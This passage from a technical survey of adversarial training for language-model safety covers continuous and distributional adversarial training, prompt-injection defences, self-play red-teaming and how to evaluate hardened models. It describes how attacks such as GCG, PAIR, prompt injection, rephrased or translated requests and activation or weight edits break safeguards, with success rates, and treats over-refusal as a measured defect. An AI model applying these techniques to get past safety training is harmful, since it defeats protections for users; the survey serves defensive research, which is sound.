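Most of the methods that need less compute train on vectors that match no token, so it isn't obvious why they should help against text attacks. For CAT, the robustness to text must come from how the trained weights generalise, because the allowed perturbations are very unlikely to include the text attacks. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) reports that the embeddings of neighbouring tokens in Qwen 3.5 9B are about 1.15 average embedding lengths apart, while CAT usually lets an embedding move by 0.05 to 0.1 average lengths. If other models have similar spacing, CAT's search never gets near another token. GCG also works by adding tokens to the prompt, which CAT never does.

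Fu and Wang offer a theory of how this could happen, using their simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. Along with their bound on the error under attack, they derive a formula for the trained model's prediction, and a special case shows where the robustness comes from. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a long prompt, the formula reduces to

$$\hat y = \frac{w^2}{w^2+\epsilon^2}\; b\,x$$

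where b is the slope that the examples suggest, x is the new input and w is the weight that turns inputs into embeddings. An attacker who alters the examples changes b, and the fraction in front shrinks that change.

| ε / w | Fraction | Error with no attack, as share of variance | Effect of a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
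| 3 | 0.1 | 81% | 10% |

Training on perturbed embeddings therefore teaches this model to rely less on its prompt, which also protects it from changes to the input. Training with a small ε weakens attacks more than it hurts ordinary predictions. With a very large ε, the model ignores the examples and always predicts a value near zero, much as an over-trained chat model refuses everything. The bound cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because it includes a constant that can account for the error of always predicting zero.

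The theory also suggests that the length of an attack matters little. In the bound, altering M of the N examples by up to ρ each multiplies the main term by 1 + Mρ²/N². With 100 examples and ρ = 1, going from 5 altered examples to 50 raises this factor only from 1.0005 to 1.005. An earlier paper by Fu and colleagues (2025) studied training on altered examples directly, without embeddings. According to Fu and Wang, it proved that altering very few examples during training can make the model strongly robust. If the result carries over to language models, training on short adversarial suffixes would protect against much longer ones, and short suffixes take less work to find.

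That is a big "if", because the simplified model differs from a language model in several ways:

- It has one layer of attention, without the softmax step that makes real attention nonlinear.
- Its inputs are normally distributed numbers, and the attacker wants a wrong number, not a harmful answer.
- The attacker alters examples already in the prompt and cannot add new ones.
- The proof assumes a particular starting point for the weights and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself.

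The most important difference is probably that the simplified model's inputs can change by small amounts. An input change of length ρ moves an embedding by at most ρ times the largest singular value of the embedding matrix, so a large enough training radius covers every allowed attack. Fu and Wang compare tokens to vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two different vectors of this kind are √2 apart, so replacing a token always changes the input by √2. CAT's small radius doesn't cover such a replacement, so the theory makes the transfer to text more plausible but doesn't fully explain it.

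#### Evening out the singular values

The bound does lead to a practical proposal. Its main term is proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, divided by the fourth power of the smallest one plus ε⁴. Take ε = 0.5. With three singular values of 1, this ratio is 2.8. With values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which have the same average, it is 49. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT's loss,

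$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

which pulls the singular values σᵢ towards their average. They call the result ER-CAT. It added between about 90 and 200 seconds to training runs that took up to 16 minutes. In the table, win rate is again how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT |
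|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 20.6% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% | 18.0% | 16.0% |

ER-CAT improved Vicuna's answers a lot and Llama 2's robustness somewhat, but it made Llama 3.1's answers considerably worse. The penalty's contribution is also unclear. The ER-CAT runs gave the adversarial losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the CAT runs, and the lower weight alone could improve the answers. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect on answers or robustness. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser cancels changes in β, but an optimiser of this kind mainly cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient,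 not in the balance between two losses. Running ER-CAT with β = 0 and the adversarial weight still at 0.1 would show how much the penalty contributed.

### Prompt injection: stored text attacks against a continuous attacker

The clearest example of vectors working where text attacks failed comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads while doing something else. Penman defends against this with an overlay, a set of small trained networks that adjust the hidden activations wherever the prompt contains untrusted text, so that the model reads the text without following instructions in it. The underlying model stays frozen, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave the overlay out.

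An attacker who could read all the weights but change only the untrusted text used GCG to break the overlay on 36 of 50 test items (72%). Penman first trained the overlay on a stored collection of GCG attacks. The overlay learned to block those attacks, but new ones still worked. The attack success rate fell to 28% at best and then rose again.

He then replaced the stored attacks with a continuous attacker that starts afresh at every training step. It can move each embedding in the injected text by up to twice the average embedding length, far more than CAT allows. Given the token spacing above, this is enough to turn any token into any other, so the allowed set includes every text that fits in those positions. The search runs for up to 600 steps, compared with ten in CAT. The attacker can move the surrounding document's embeddings only slightly, so that the document's meaning, and therefore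 the correct answer, stays the same.

After 300 updates, which took about three hours on eight H100 processors, GCG broke 7 of the 50 items (14%). It now failed on 32 of the 36 items it had broken before. Another 100 updates brought no further improvement. The new training differed from the old in both the kind of attack and its freshness, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. Freshness probably helped, because *MixAT* found a similar effect with jailbreaks. When all its training attacks came from the original model instead of the current one, the combined attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

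The main measure of benign performance, how often the model still answers a legitimate extra question, barely changed. In the main run, the rate fell from 93.7% to 93.1% on 9,160 items, which is statistically significant. In a repeat of the experiment from an earlier version of the overlay, it fell from 92.8% to 92.4% on 1,000 items, a difference that could be chance.

The loss was larger on a harder test, which required the model to copy strings of random tokens from the untrusted text. It copied 92.7% of them exactly before adversarial training and 28.0% after. It still copied ordinary passages almost perfectly, so the damage is mainly where the context doesn't help predict the next token. This would matter to someone who uses the model to copy unusual strings exactly, and it wouldn't be visible in an average over ordinary questions.

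The hardened overlay also remained vulnerable to an attacker that Penman had not trained against. This attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, had ten attempts at each of 1,024 items, and the automatic judge counted 83.6% of the items as broken. After reading those cases, Penman concluded that the target model had actually followed a planted instruction or false premise on 31.4% of items. Most of these attacks stated falsehoods instead of giving orders, and the overlay's training had taught the model only to ignore orders.

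## Which harmful prompts to train on

Most of the methods so far start from a list of harmful requests and differ in how they attack each one, but the choice of requests can matter as much as the attack. A model may refuse every request on the list under strong perturbations and still comply when a user rephrases one in the past tense or translates it into a language that is rare in the model's training data. Hu and colleagues cite both failures from earlier research and argue that work on adversarial training has concentrated on the attack and neglected the prompts.

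### Search error and coverage error

The min-max formula averages the worst-case loss over all the data a model will face. Training can only approximate this. It uses a finite list of prompts, and for each prompt it uses the worst perturbation that the search happened to find. Let $R$ be the true worst-case loss averaged over every harmful prompt people might send, $R_{\text{list}}$ the same average over the training list, and $\hat R_{\text{list}}$ the average that the search finds. Then

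$$R-\hat R_{\text{list}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{list}}-\hat R_{\text{list}})}_{\text{search error}} + \underbrace{(R-R_{\text{list}})}_{\text{coverage error}}$$

Suppose the search finds a loss of 0.2, the true worst case around the listed prompts is 0.3, and the average over all phrasings is 1.5. The model is then much weaker than training suggests, and a perfect search would close only 0.1 of the 1.3 gap.

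A past-tense request falls under coverage error because it lies outside the region the search explores. CAT's small perturbations can't turn one word into another, let alone change the number of words, so more search steps don't help. The model has to generalise from the listed prompts to the new phrasing, or the trainer has to add prompts closer to it.

### Perturbing paraphrases

MixAT adds such prompts by rewording the requests before perturbing them. Another language model rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the inner loop then searches the embeddings around the rewritten text. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of a request x, the allowed set is

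$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

By default, MixAT perturbs reworded requests in half of the batches and plain ones in the other half. *MixAT* compares this with DualAT, a simpler mixture that trains on reworded requests without perturbation and on plain requests with it. The table gives combined attack success rates over plain requests and six attacks.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
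|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Perturbed plain requests (CAT) | 82.5% | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| Reworded requests, no perturbation | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| Both, but separately (DualAT) | 37.5% | 22.5% | not tested |
| MixAT | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| MixAT with GCG on a tenth of the examples | 15% | 7.5% | 5% |

Neither CAT nor training on reworded requests lowers the combined rate much alone, because each leaves the model open to a different attack. On Llama 3, PAIR still broke the CAT model on 70% of requests, and GCG broke the model trained only on reworded requests on 52.5%. Using both methods together largely fixes this. It also worked on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, where the combined rate was 7.5%, compared with 82.5% for CAT.

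MixAT's advantage over DualAT is less certain. It is five requests out of 40 on Llama and three on Zephyr. One possible reason for this advantage is that, of the kinds of training prompts, perturbed rewordings were the least similar to the original request and the closest to GCG's prompts.

On Llama 3, MixAT was more vulnerable than CAT to GCG, the only attack in the set that uses the model's gradients, and this weakness matters for open models. GCG broke MixAT on 22.5% of requests, compared with 7.5% for CAT. The combined rate for all attacks on MixAT was 25%, so GCG succeeded on nearly all the requests where any attack did. On Zephyr and Qwen 14B, the two methods did equally well against GCG. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training examples cut its success rate on Llama to 2.5%, but training took several times as much compute.

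Training on too many reworded requests can also make the model easier to attack, because it then sees too few plain ones. Training Qwen 32B only on reworded requests raised the attack success rate from 10% to 17.5% for plain requests and from 17.5% to 55% for AutoDAN.

Better coverage doesn't replace the inner loop either. Llama's combined rate still rose from 25% to 52.5% when all the attacks came from the original model. The rewordings come from a separate model in any case, so the likely cause is that the perturbations went stale as the weights changed. (The starting rate of 12.5% given earlier for Zephyr comes from the text of *MixAT*, whose main results give 15%, a difference of one request.)

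### Sampling prompts that lead to a harmful answer

Persuasion is only one way to reword a request, and someone had to think of it. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), from Hu and colleagues, instead starts with a harmful answer and samples prompts that could plausibly have led to it.

Let q(x, y) be the distribution of prompts and answers in natural text. If we keep only the pairs with harmful answers, q(x | y), the distribution of prompts for each remaining answer, stays the same. The trainer can therefore take a harmful answer y from an existing dataset and sample prompts from q(x | y). An ordinary language model is badly suited to this because it is trained to predict an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model is trained to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can hold the answer fixed and fill in the prompt.

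Hu and colleagues used a diffusion model called LLaDA with the harmful answers in HarmBench's training data. They tried the sampled prompts on the model they wanted to harden and kept the 16 that worked best for each harmful behaviour, or 1,600 in total. DAT then runs continuous adversarial training on these prompts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

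The expectation addresses the coverage error, and the maximisation addresses the search error. The two logarithmic terms are CAT's "away" and "toward" losses, and the last term keeps the model's predictions on benign prompts close to those of the original model. The researchers removed CAT's cut-offs and found that this improved robustness. They also put no practical limit on the size of the perturbation, so only the number of search steps limits its strength. They made the same changes to the CAT models they used for comparison.

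#### What the bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that if the diffusion model imitates natural prompts well, then a low loss on its prompts implies a low loss on natural ones. The measure of imitation is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M, and the distance between q(x | y) and the diffusion model's distribution averages at most η over harmful answers, then

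$$|R-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

With M = 5 and η = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1. With η = 1, the bound is 10, which is trivial because two numbers between −5 and 5 can't differ by more than 10.

Nobody can measure η, because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown. For whole prompts it is probably large, since small errors in predicting each token add up over a sentence. The theorem also applies to an average over everything the diffusion model might produce, whereas the training used 16 selected prompts per behaviour. Selecting them changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to the trained models. The theorem gives a reason to sample prompts, but the evidence that DAT works has to come from experiments.

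#### Results

The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark separate from the training data. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered copies of a request. The "Diffusion" attack obtains prompts from a diffusion model, as DAT does for training. The combined rate also includes repeated plain requests.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
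| Llama 3 8B | None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| | Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
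| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| | MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

(Circuit breakers are a different kind of training, which redirects a model's internal representations of harmful content toward refusal.)

DAT's combined rate is less than half that of any other defence on Llama, and less than a quarter on Qwen. The Llama results also show that DAT needs both diffusion prompts and perturbations, because each alone addresses only one of the two kinds of error. CAT stops GCG and Best-of-N but not prompts from the diffusion model. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbing them cuts the diffusion attack's success rate to 23% but leaves Best-of-N's at 88%.

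However, DAT's lead depends entirely on the diffusion attack, which uses the same method as DAT's training prompts. Without that attack, the combined rate would be at least the highest of the remaining individual rates and at most their sum. On Llama, that gives 8% to 18% for DAT, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. On Qwen, DAT and MixAT would both be between 5% and 8%. So DAT and MixAT may be about equally robust to other kinds of attack.

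The diffusion attack is still a real attack, and its prompts transferred between models much better than GCG's. DAT also had to resist it on requests that weren't in training. This is good evidence that DAT generalises to new harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it generalises to new ways of disguising them. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, the two failures that motivated the method. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a different set of attacks, which broke DAT models more often than these tests did.

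Some of the difference between DAT and CAT on Qwen may also come from a more thorough search, because DAT's inner loop ran for 40 steps and CAT's for 20. On Llama, both ran for 20 steps.

#### How many prompts, and which ones

Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success on Llama from 54% to 22%. The model answered around 40% of harmless XSTest requests throughout. The main results give 32% for the model trained with 16 prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

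The choice of prompts mattered even more than their number. After matching for willingness to answer harmless requests, the diffusion attack still succeeded 61% of the time against a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, which is worse than training on one effective prompt. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must represent natural attacks faithfully. The simpler conclusion is that a prompt has to cause a failure for the model to learn much from it, because the effective and ineffective prompts came from the same diffusion model and the researchers separated them by how well they worked on the model being hardened.

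### Giving the hardest prompts more weight

A more varied set of prompts still leaves the choice of how much each one should count. The log-sum-exp in WARDEN, the reweighting method of Zhang and colleagues, comes from a second worst-case problem. Instead of weighting the n examples in a batch equally, it looks for the weights Q that make the loss as large as possible while staying within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ρ of equal weights P:

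$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal L]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big\} = \min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\mathcal L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}$$

The sum λ + κ is the temperature τ described earlier for WARDEN. The constant κ keeps τ above zero for numerical stability. In a batch of eight harmful examples, each would normally get 12.5% of the weight. With ρ = 0.1, the hardest example can get at most about 29%.

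WARDEN uses the same formula with three training methods and changes only the loss it puts in for each example:

| Method | Loss for one example |
|---|---|
| CAT | $\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)$ |
| CAPO | $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |
| MixAT | $\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x'+\delta^*)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x'+\delta^*)$ |

Here ŷ is the harmful answer, y is the safe one, x′ is a request that may be reworded, and h is the margin that CAPO compares with the original model's. The search for δ* doesn't change. CAT and MixAT also keep their retain loss outside the logarithm, so difficult attacks don't directly change the weight on benign examples.

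Zhang and colleagues tried learning λ along with the model's weights, and solving for the best λ at every step. The table shows attack success rates averaged over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Brackets show the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and method | No reweighting | λ learned | λ solved at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% (100%) | 5.6% (95%) | 5.8% (95%) |
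| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% (97.5%) | 7.8% (97.5%) | 6.5% (97.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% (100%) | 0% (65%) | 4.5% (100%) |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% (97.5%) | 38.6% (95%) | 20.6% (95%) |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 3.1% (90%) | 1.3% (100%) | not tested |

The gains are largest where the original method left many requests unprotected. Llama 3 with CAT got a perfect score, but it also refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests, which makes the score less impressive. Solving for λ at each step avoided this problem but only reduced GCG's success rate from 22.5% to 17.5%.

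Reweighting also needs careful tuning. With λ fixed at 5, the average attack success rate for CAPO on Mistral was 53.6%, higher than with no reweighting. The best results came with ρ at about 0.1. Larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because a few extreme examples dominated the training.

WARDEN can't reduce coverage error directly, because it only reweights prompts the trainer already has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks. Their tests leave out PAIR, the attack that broke CAT most often in the *MixAT* comparison on Llama 3.

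### Training an attacker alongside the defender

Both DAT and MixAT fix the source of their prompts before training starts. Another approach trains a language model to write the attacks and keeps updating it as the defender improves. This uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

#### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request to get past the defender, which answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make these look suspicious.

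The defender earns one reward if its answer is harmless and another if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one. It loses the same amount for each condition it fails, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each reward is one point, a defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful prompts but 0 on harmless ones, where a helpful answer would score 2. The attacker can therefore exploit over-refusal. The attacker also gets a reward for preserving the original intent, so that it can't win by turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

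Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe according to the judge. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee at least zero by refusing. If some prompt gave the defender a negative expected score, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

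The theorem only controls the average score for each prompt. A defender that earns 0.1 on 95% of its answers and −1 on the other 5% averages 0.045, which satisfies the theorem although one answer in 20 is harmful. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out such a defender by using a stricter equilibrium, in which every answer the defender might give must be a best response to the prompt. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because a defender that responds perfectly to every possible prompt is obviously safe. Neither proof shows that training will produce one.

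#### Separate models

MAGIC trains the attacker and defender as separate models. Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles' opposing goals produce conflicting gradients when they share weights. The attacker is first trained on examples of 20 rewriting styles, since an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternates between the two models, keeping one frozen while updating the other.

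Wen and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen 2.5 7B against attacks that neither had used in training. These included TAP, which, like PAIR, has a language model refine its prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo, a later automated attack.

| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
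| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did better than Self-RedTeam against every attack, but MAGIC's combined attack success rate must be at least 54.7%. In a separate test of attacks spread over several turns, MAGIC cut the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

#### Whether the attacker needs to keep learning

The two papers disagree about the benefit of an attacker that adapts during training. Liu and colleagues compared self-play, in which the attacker and defender train together, with training the same defender on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful answers 27.2% of the time after self-play and 51.4% after training on fixed attacks. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic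 made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a frozen attacker model, which still writes new prompts but doesn't improve. On adversarial prompts from the same benchmark, the frozen attacker produced the more robust defender:

| Training of Qwen 2.5 7B | Harmful prompts that succeed | Harmless but suspicious prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
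| Plain requests only, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Attacker that keeps learning (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Here a learning attacker reduced unnecessary refusals but did not improve robustness. Reinforcement learning on plain requests alone did as well on harmful prompts as training against the frozen attacker, but the model then refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Training on disguised harmless requests probably teaches the model to judge the request instead of the disguise.

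#### An attacker with no examples to imitate

MAGIC's attacker learns from known styles of attack, which might limit what it discovers. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, give their attacker no examples and let it learn from the reward alone:

$$\text{reward} = \text{bypass}\times\text{intent}$$

The bypass score is zero if the defender refuses, and otherwise measures how specific and convincing its answer is. The intent score measures whether the answer fulfils the original request. Multiplying the two scores stops the attacker from drifting toward harmless questions. For example, a rewrite that scores 1.0 for bypass and 0.2 for intent has a higher average than one that scores 0.5 and 0.6 (0.6 compared with 0.55), but a lower product (0.2 compared with 0.3).

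Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, on the successful rewrites and then tested it against five kinds of attack that weren't in its training. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more convincing and specific harmful answers. The average fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. When they repeated the training with prompts from PAIR, the reduction was 28.6%, and most of the benefit was against PAIR attacks. This is the clearest evidence here that the source of the prompts matters, because nothing else in the training changed.

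CHASE did little against the translated requests in the tests. On JailbreakBench, the defended model refused 77% of them, down from 92% before training, and the average score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. On a second set of requests, refusals rose from 54% to 69%. The scores are low in absolute terms, but the results show that broader training in English doesn't necessarily carry over to other languages. Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that the training slightly weakened the model's safety in those languages. Developers worried about translated requests should include some in the training data.

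#### Self-play at a large scale

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest published experiment of this kind. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, with about as much compute as it used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models. The attacker mostly learned prompt injection. It can edit one document or tool result, test the attack on the defender, and revise the attack based on the result. The defender earns reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing the user's task.

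GPT-Red trained against many defenders at once and learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with a frozen defender. In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues also found that a defender trained against a learning attacker became more robust to held-out direct prompt injections than one trained against a frozen attacker.

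OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on held-out sets of indirect injections, which included types of task absent from the robustness training. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% succeeded. For direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6, though the two models differ in many other ways.

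These results are impressive for prompt injection but are much weaker evidence about jailbreaks. GPT-Red was trained less on requests that violate content policies, and the published robustness results for GPT-5.6 are about injections.

#### Why white-box robustness needs a separate test

All four learned attackers write text without using gradients. GPT-Red often sees the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which is more than an ordinary user gets, but it can't read the weights or activations. Training against such an attacker reduces coverage error because it covers many phrasings that people might really send. It does little to reduce search error because the attacker doesn't search for the worst case around any of those phrasings.

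GCG results depend heavily on how the test is run. CHASE's GCG test used jailbreaks optimised on other models, and none of them worked. Wen and colleagues ran GCG on the trained MAGIC defender itself, and it succeeded on 11.3% of requests, a large improvement on 43.9%. This is a level-two test, but it does not cover attackers who change activations or weights. Shah and colleagues' defended Qwen3 8B resisted a learned text attacker completely but still failed when someone edited its activations.

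A developer could try to get both kinds of robustness by using a learned attacker's prompts as starting points for continuous perturbations. MixAT's training works with text from any attack, so this would require few changes to the method. The developer would still need to test the resulting model by running gradient-based text attacks against its final weights and, if outsiders will have access to those weights, attacks on its activations and weights too.

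## Testing the trained model against attackers with full access

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were weak. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, treat an attack as a lower bound. It establishes that the model can fail at least this badly, and a better attack may do more damage. An upper bound would need a proof that no allowed attack can do worse, and most methods for such proofs did not scale even to large image datasets. The tester therefore has to look for the strongest attack available. A sensible order starts with the attacks that need the least access:

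1. Run text attacks on the original model, keep the ones that work, and run those on the hardened model. Include kinds of attack that its training did not use.
2. Sample several answers to each attacked request, and have people check the judge's verdicts.
3. Report the combined attack success rate with a confidence interval, and repeat the runs.
4. Search for perturbations of the embeddings, first within a limit and then without one.
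5. Remove refusal directions and prune neurons, locating both afresh in the hardened model.
6. Fine-tune the model on harmful examples with many different settings, and check that it still works afterwards.

### Text attacks

An attack that already fails on the original model can't show that hardening helped. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) ran AutoDAN against Llama 3 8B and got a 0% success rate before any hardening, so the 0% for each of the five hardened versions isn't evidence of improvement. On Gemma 2 9B, the same attack had an 81% success rate before hardening, so a fall to 0.5% is strong evidence that hardening helped.

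Attacks that adapt to their target should be run against the hardened model itself. Coalson and Hong did this for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Their other three attacks disguise each request in a way that doesn't depend on the model. One of these, FlipAttack, changes the order of the words, and it succeeded on 21.5% of requests to their hardened Gemma 2 9B. The success rate averaged over all six attacks was only 4.6%, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds must be at least 21.5%.

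A tester can also check whether the attack's search works well. Schwinn and colleagues recommend confirming that an attack succeeds more often when it gets more computation. If it doesn't, the search is probably stuck. They also suggest testing attacks on a problem with a known solution, such as a model fine-tuned to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Because a working prompt exists, failure to find one shows a weakness in the attack.

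Automated attacks also miss some jailbreaks that people find. Schwinn and colleagues point out that people discovered, for example, that phrasing a request politely or in the past tense jailbreaks many models. A test plan should therefore include human testers.

### What 40 requests can establish

Suppose a hardened model fails on 2 of 40 requests, a common sample size in this field. The measured rate is 5%, but another 40 requests might have given a different figure. The usual textbook interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which can't be right at the lower end. The Wilson interval behaves better with small counts:

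$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Successful attacks | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 2 of 40 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 7.1% to 29.1% |
| 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

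If 2 of 40 attacks succeed, the true success rate could still be one in six. Even if none succeed, it could be about one in eleven.

If two models face the same requests, comparing them request by request is more precise than comparing their intervals. Suppose one model fails on 2 of 40 requests and the other fails on the same 2 plus 4 more. Only those 4 requests distinguish the models. If the models were equally robust, one model would do better on all 4 with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so this result isn't strong evidence of a difference. Adding GCG to MixAT's training produced a gap of this size on Qwen 14B, 5% against 15%, and the evidence would be weaker still if the two models' failures overlapped less than in this example.

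Coalson and Hong had far more data, with up to 200 requests, six attacks and five models. They resampled the requests 10,000 times to see how much the averages varied. The average attack success rate was 1.64% with their method and 2.08% with latent adversarial training, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

These intervals account only for which requests ended up in the sample, not for randomness in the attack or in the model's answers. Xu and colleagues warn that an attack can have a high success rate in one run and fail to reproduce it in another. Schwinn and colleagues add that results can depend on the chat template, the numerical precision of the weights, and the version of the software library. A tester should run the original and hardened models in the same setup, repeat everything with new random seeds, and report how much the results vary.

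### Several answers to each request

A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues that most evaluations give this randomness too little weight. Many early attacks looked for one prompt that works reliably when the model always takes the most probable token. Many later ones try many prompts, each with a lower chance of success. The paper makes the number of sampled answers part of the attack, so the attacker can divide a fixed budget between improving the prompt and drawing more answers.

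If one answer is harmful with probability q, the chance that at least one of k answers is harmful is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each independently sampled answer has a 5% chance of being harmful (q = 5%), the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 5% with one sample, 64% with 20 and 99% with 100. A test that always takes the most probable token might report 0% for this model, although an attacker who samples 100 answers would nearly always succeed. A service with many users will also produce harmful answers by chance.

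Sampling more answers per request also makes a false alarm from the judge more likely. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of safe answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, it will mark at least one of 20 safe answers as harmful 46% of the time. A person can catch these mistakes by reading at least one answer marked harmful for every request counted as broken, which takes an afternoon at most for 40 requests.

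### How the judge can change the ranking

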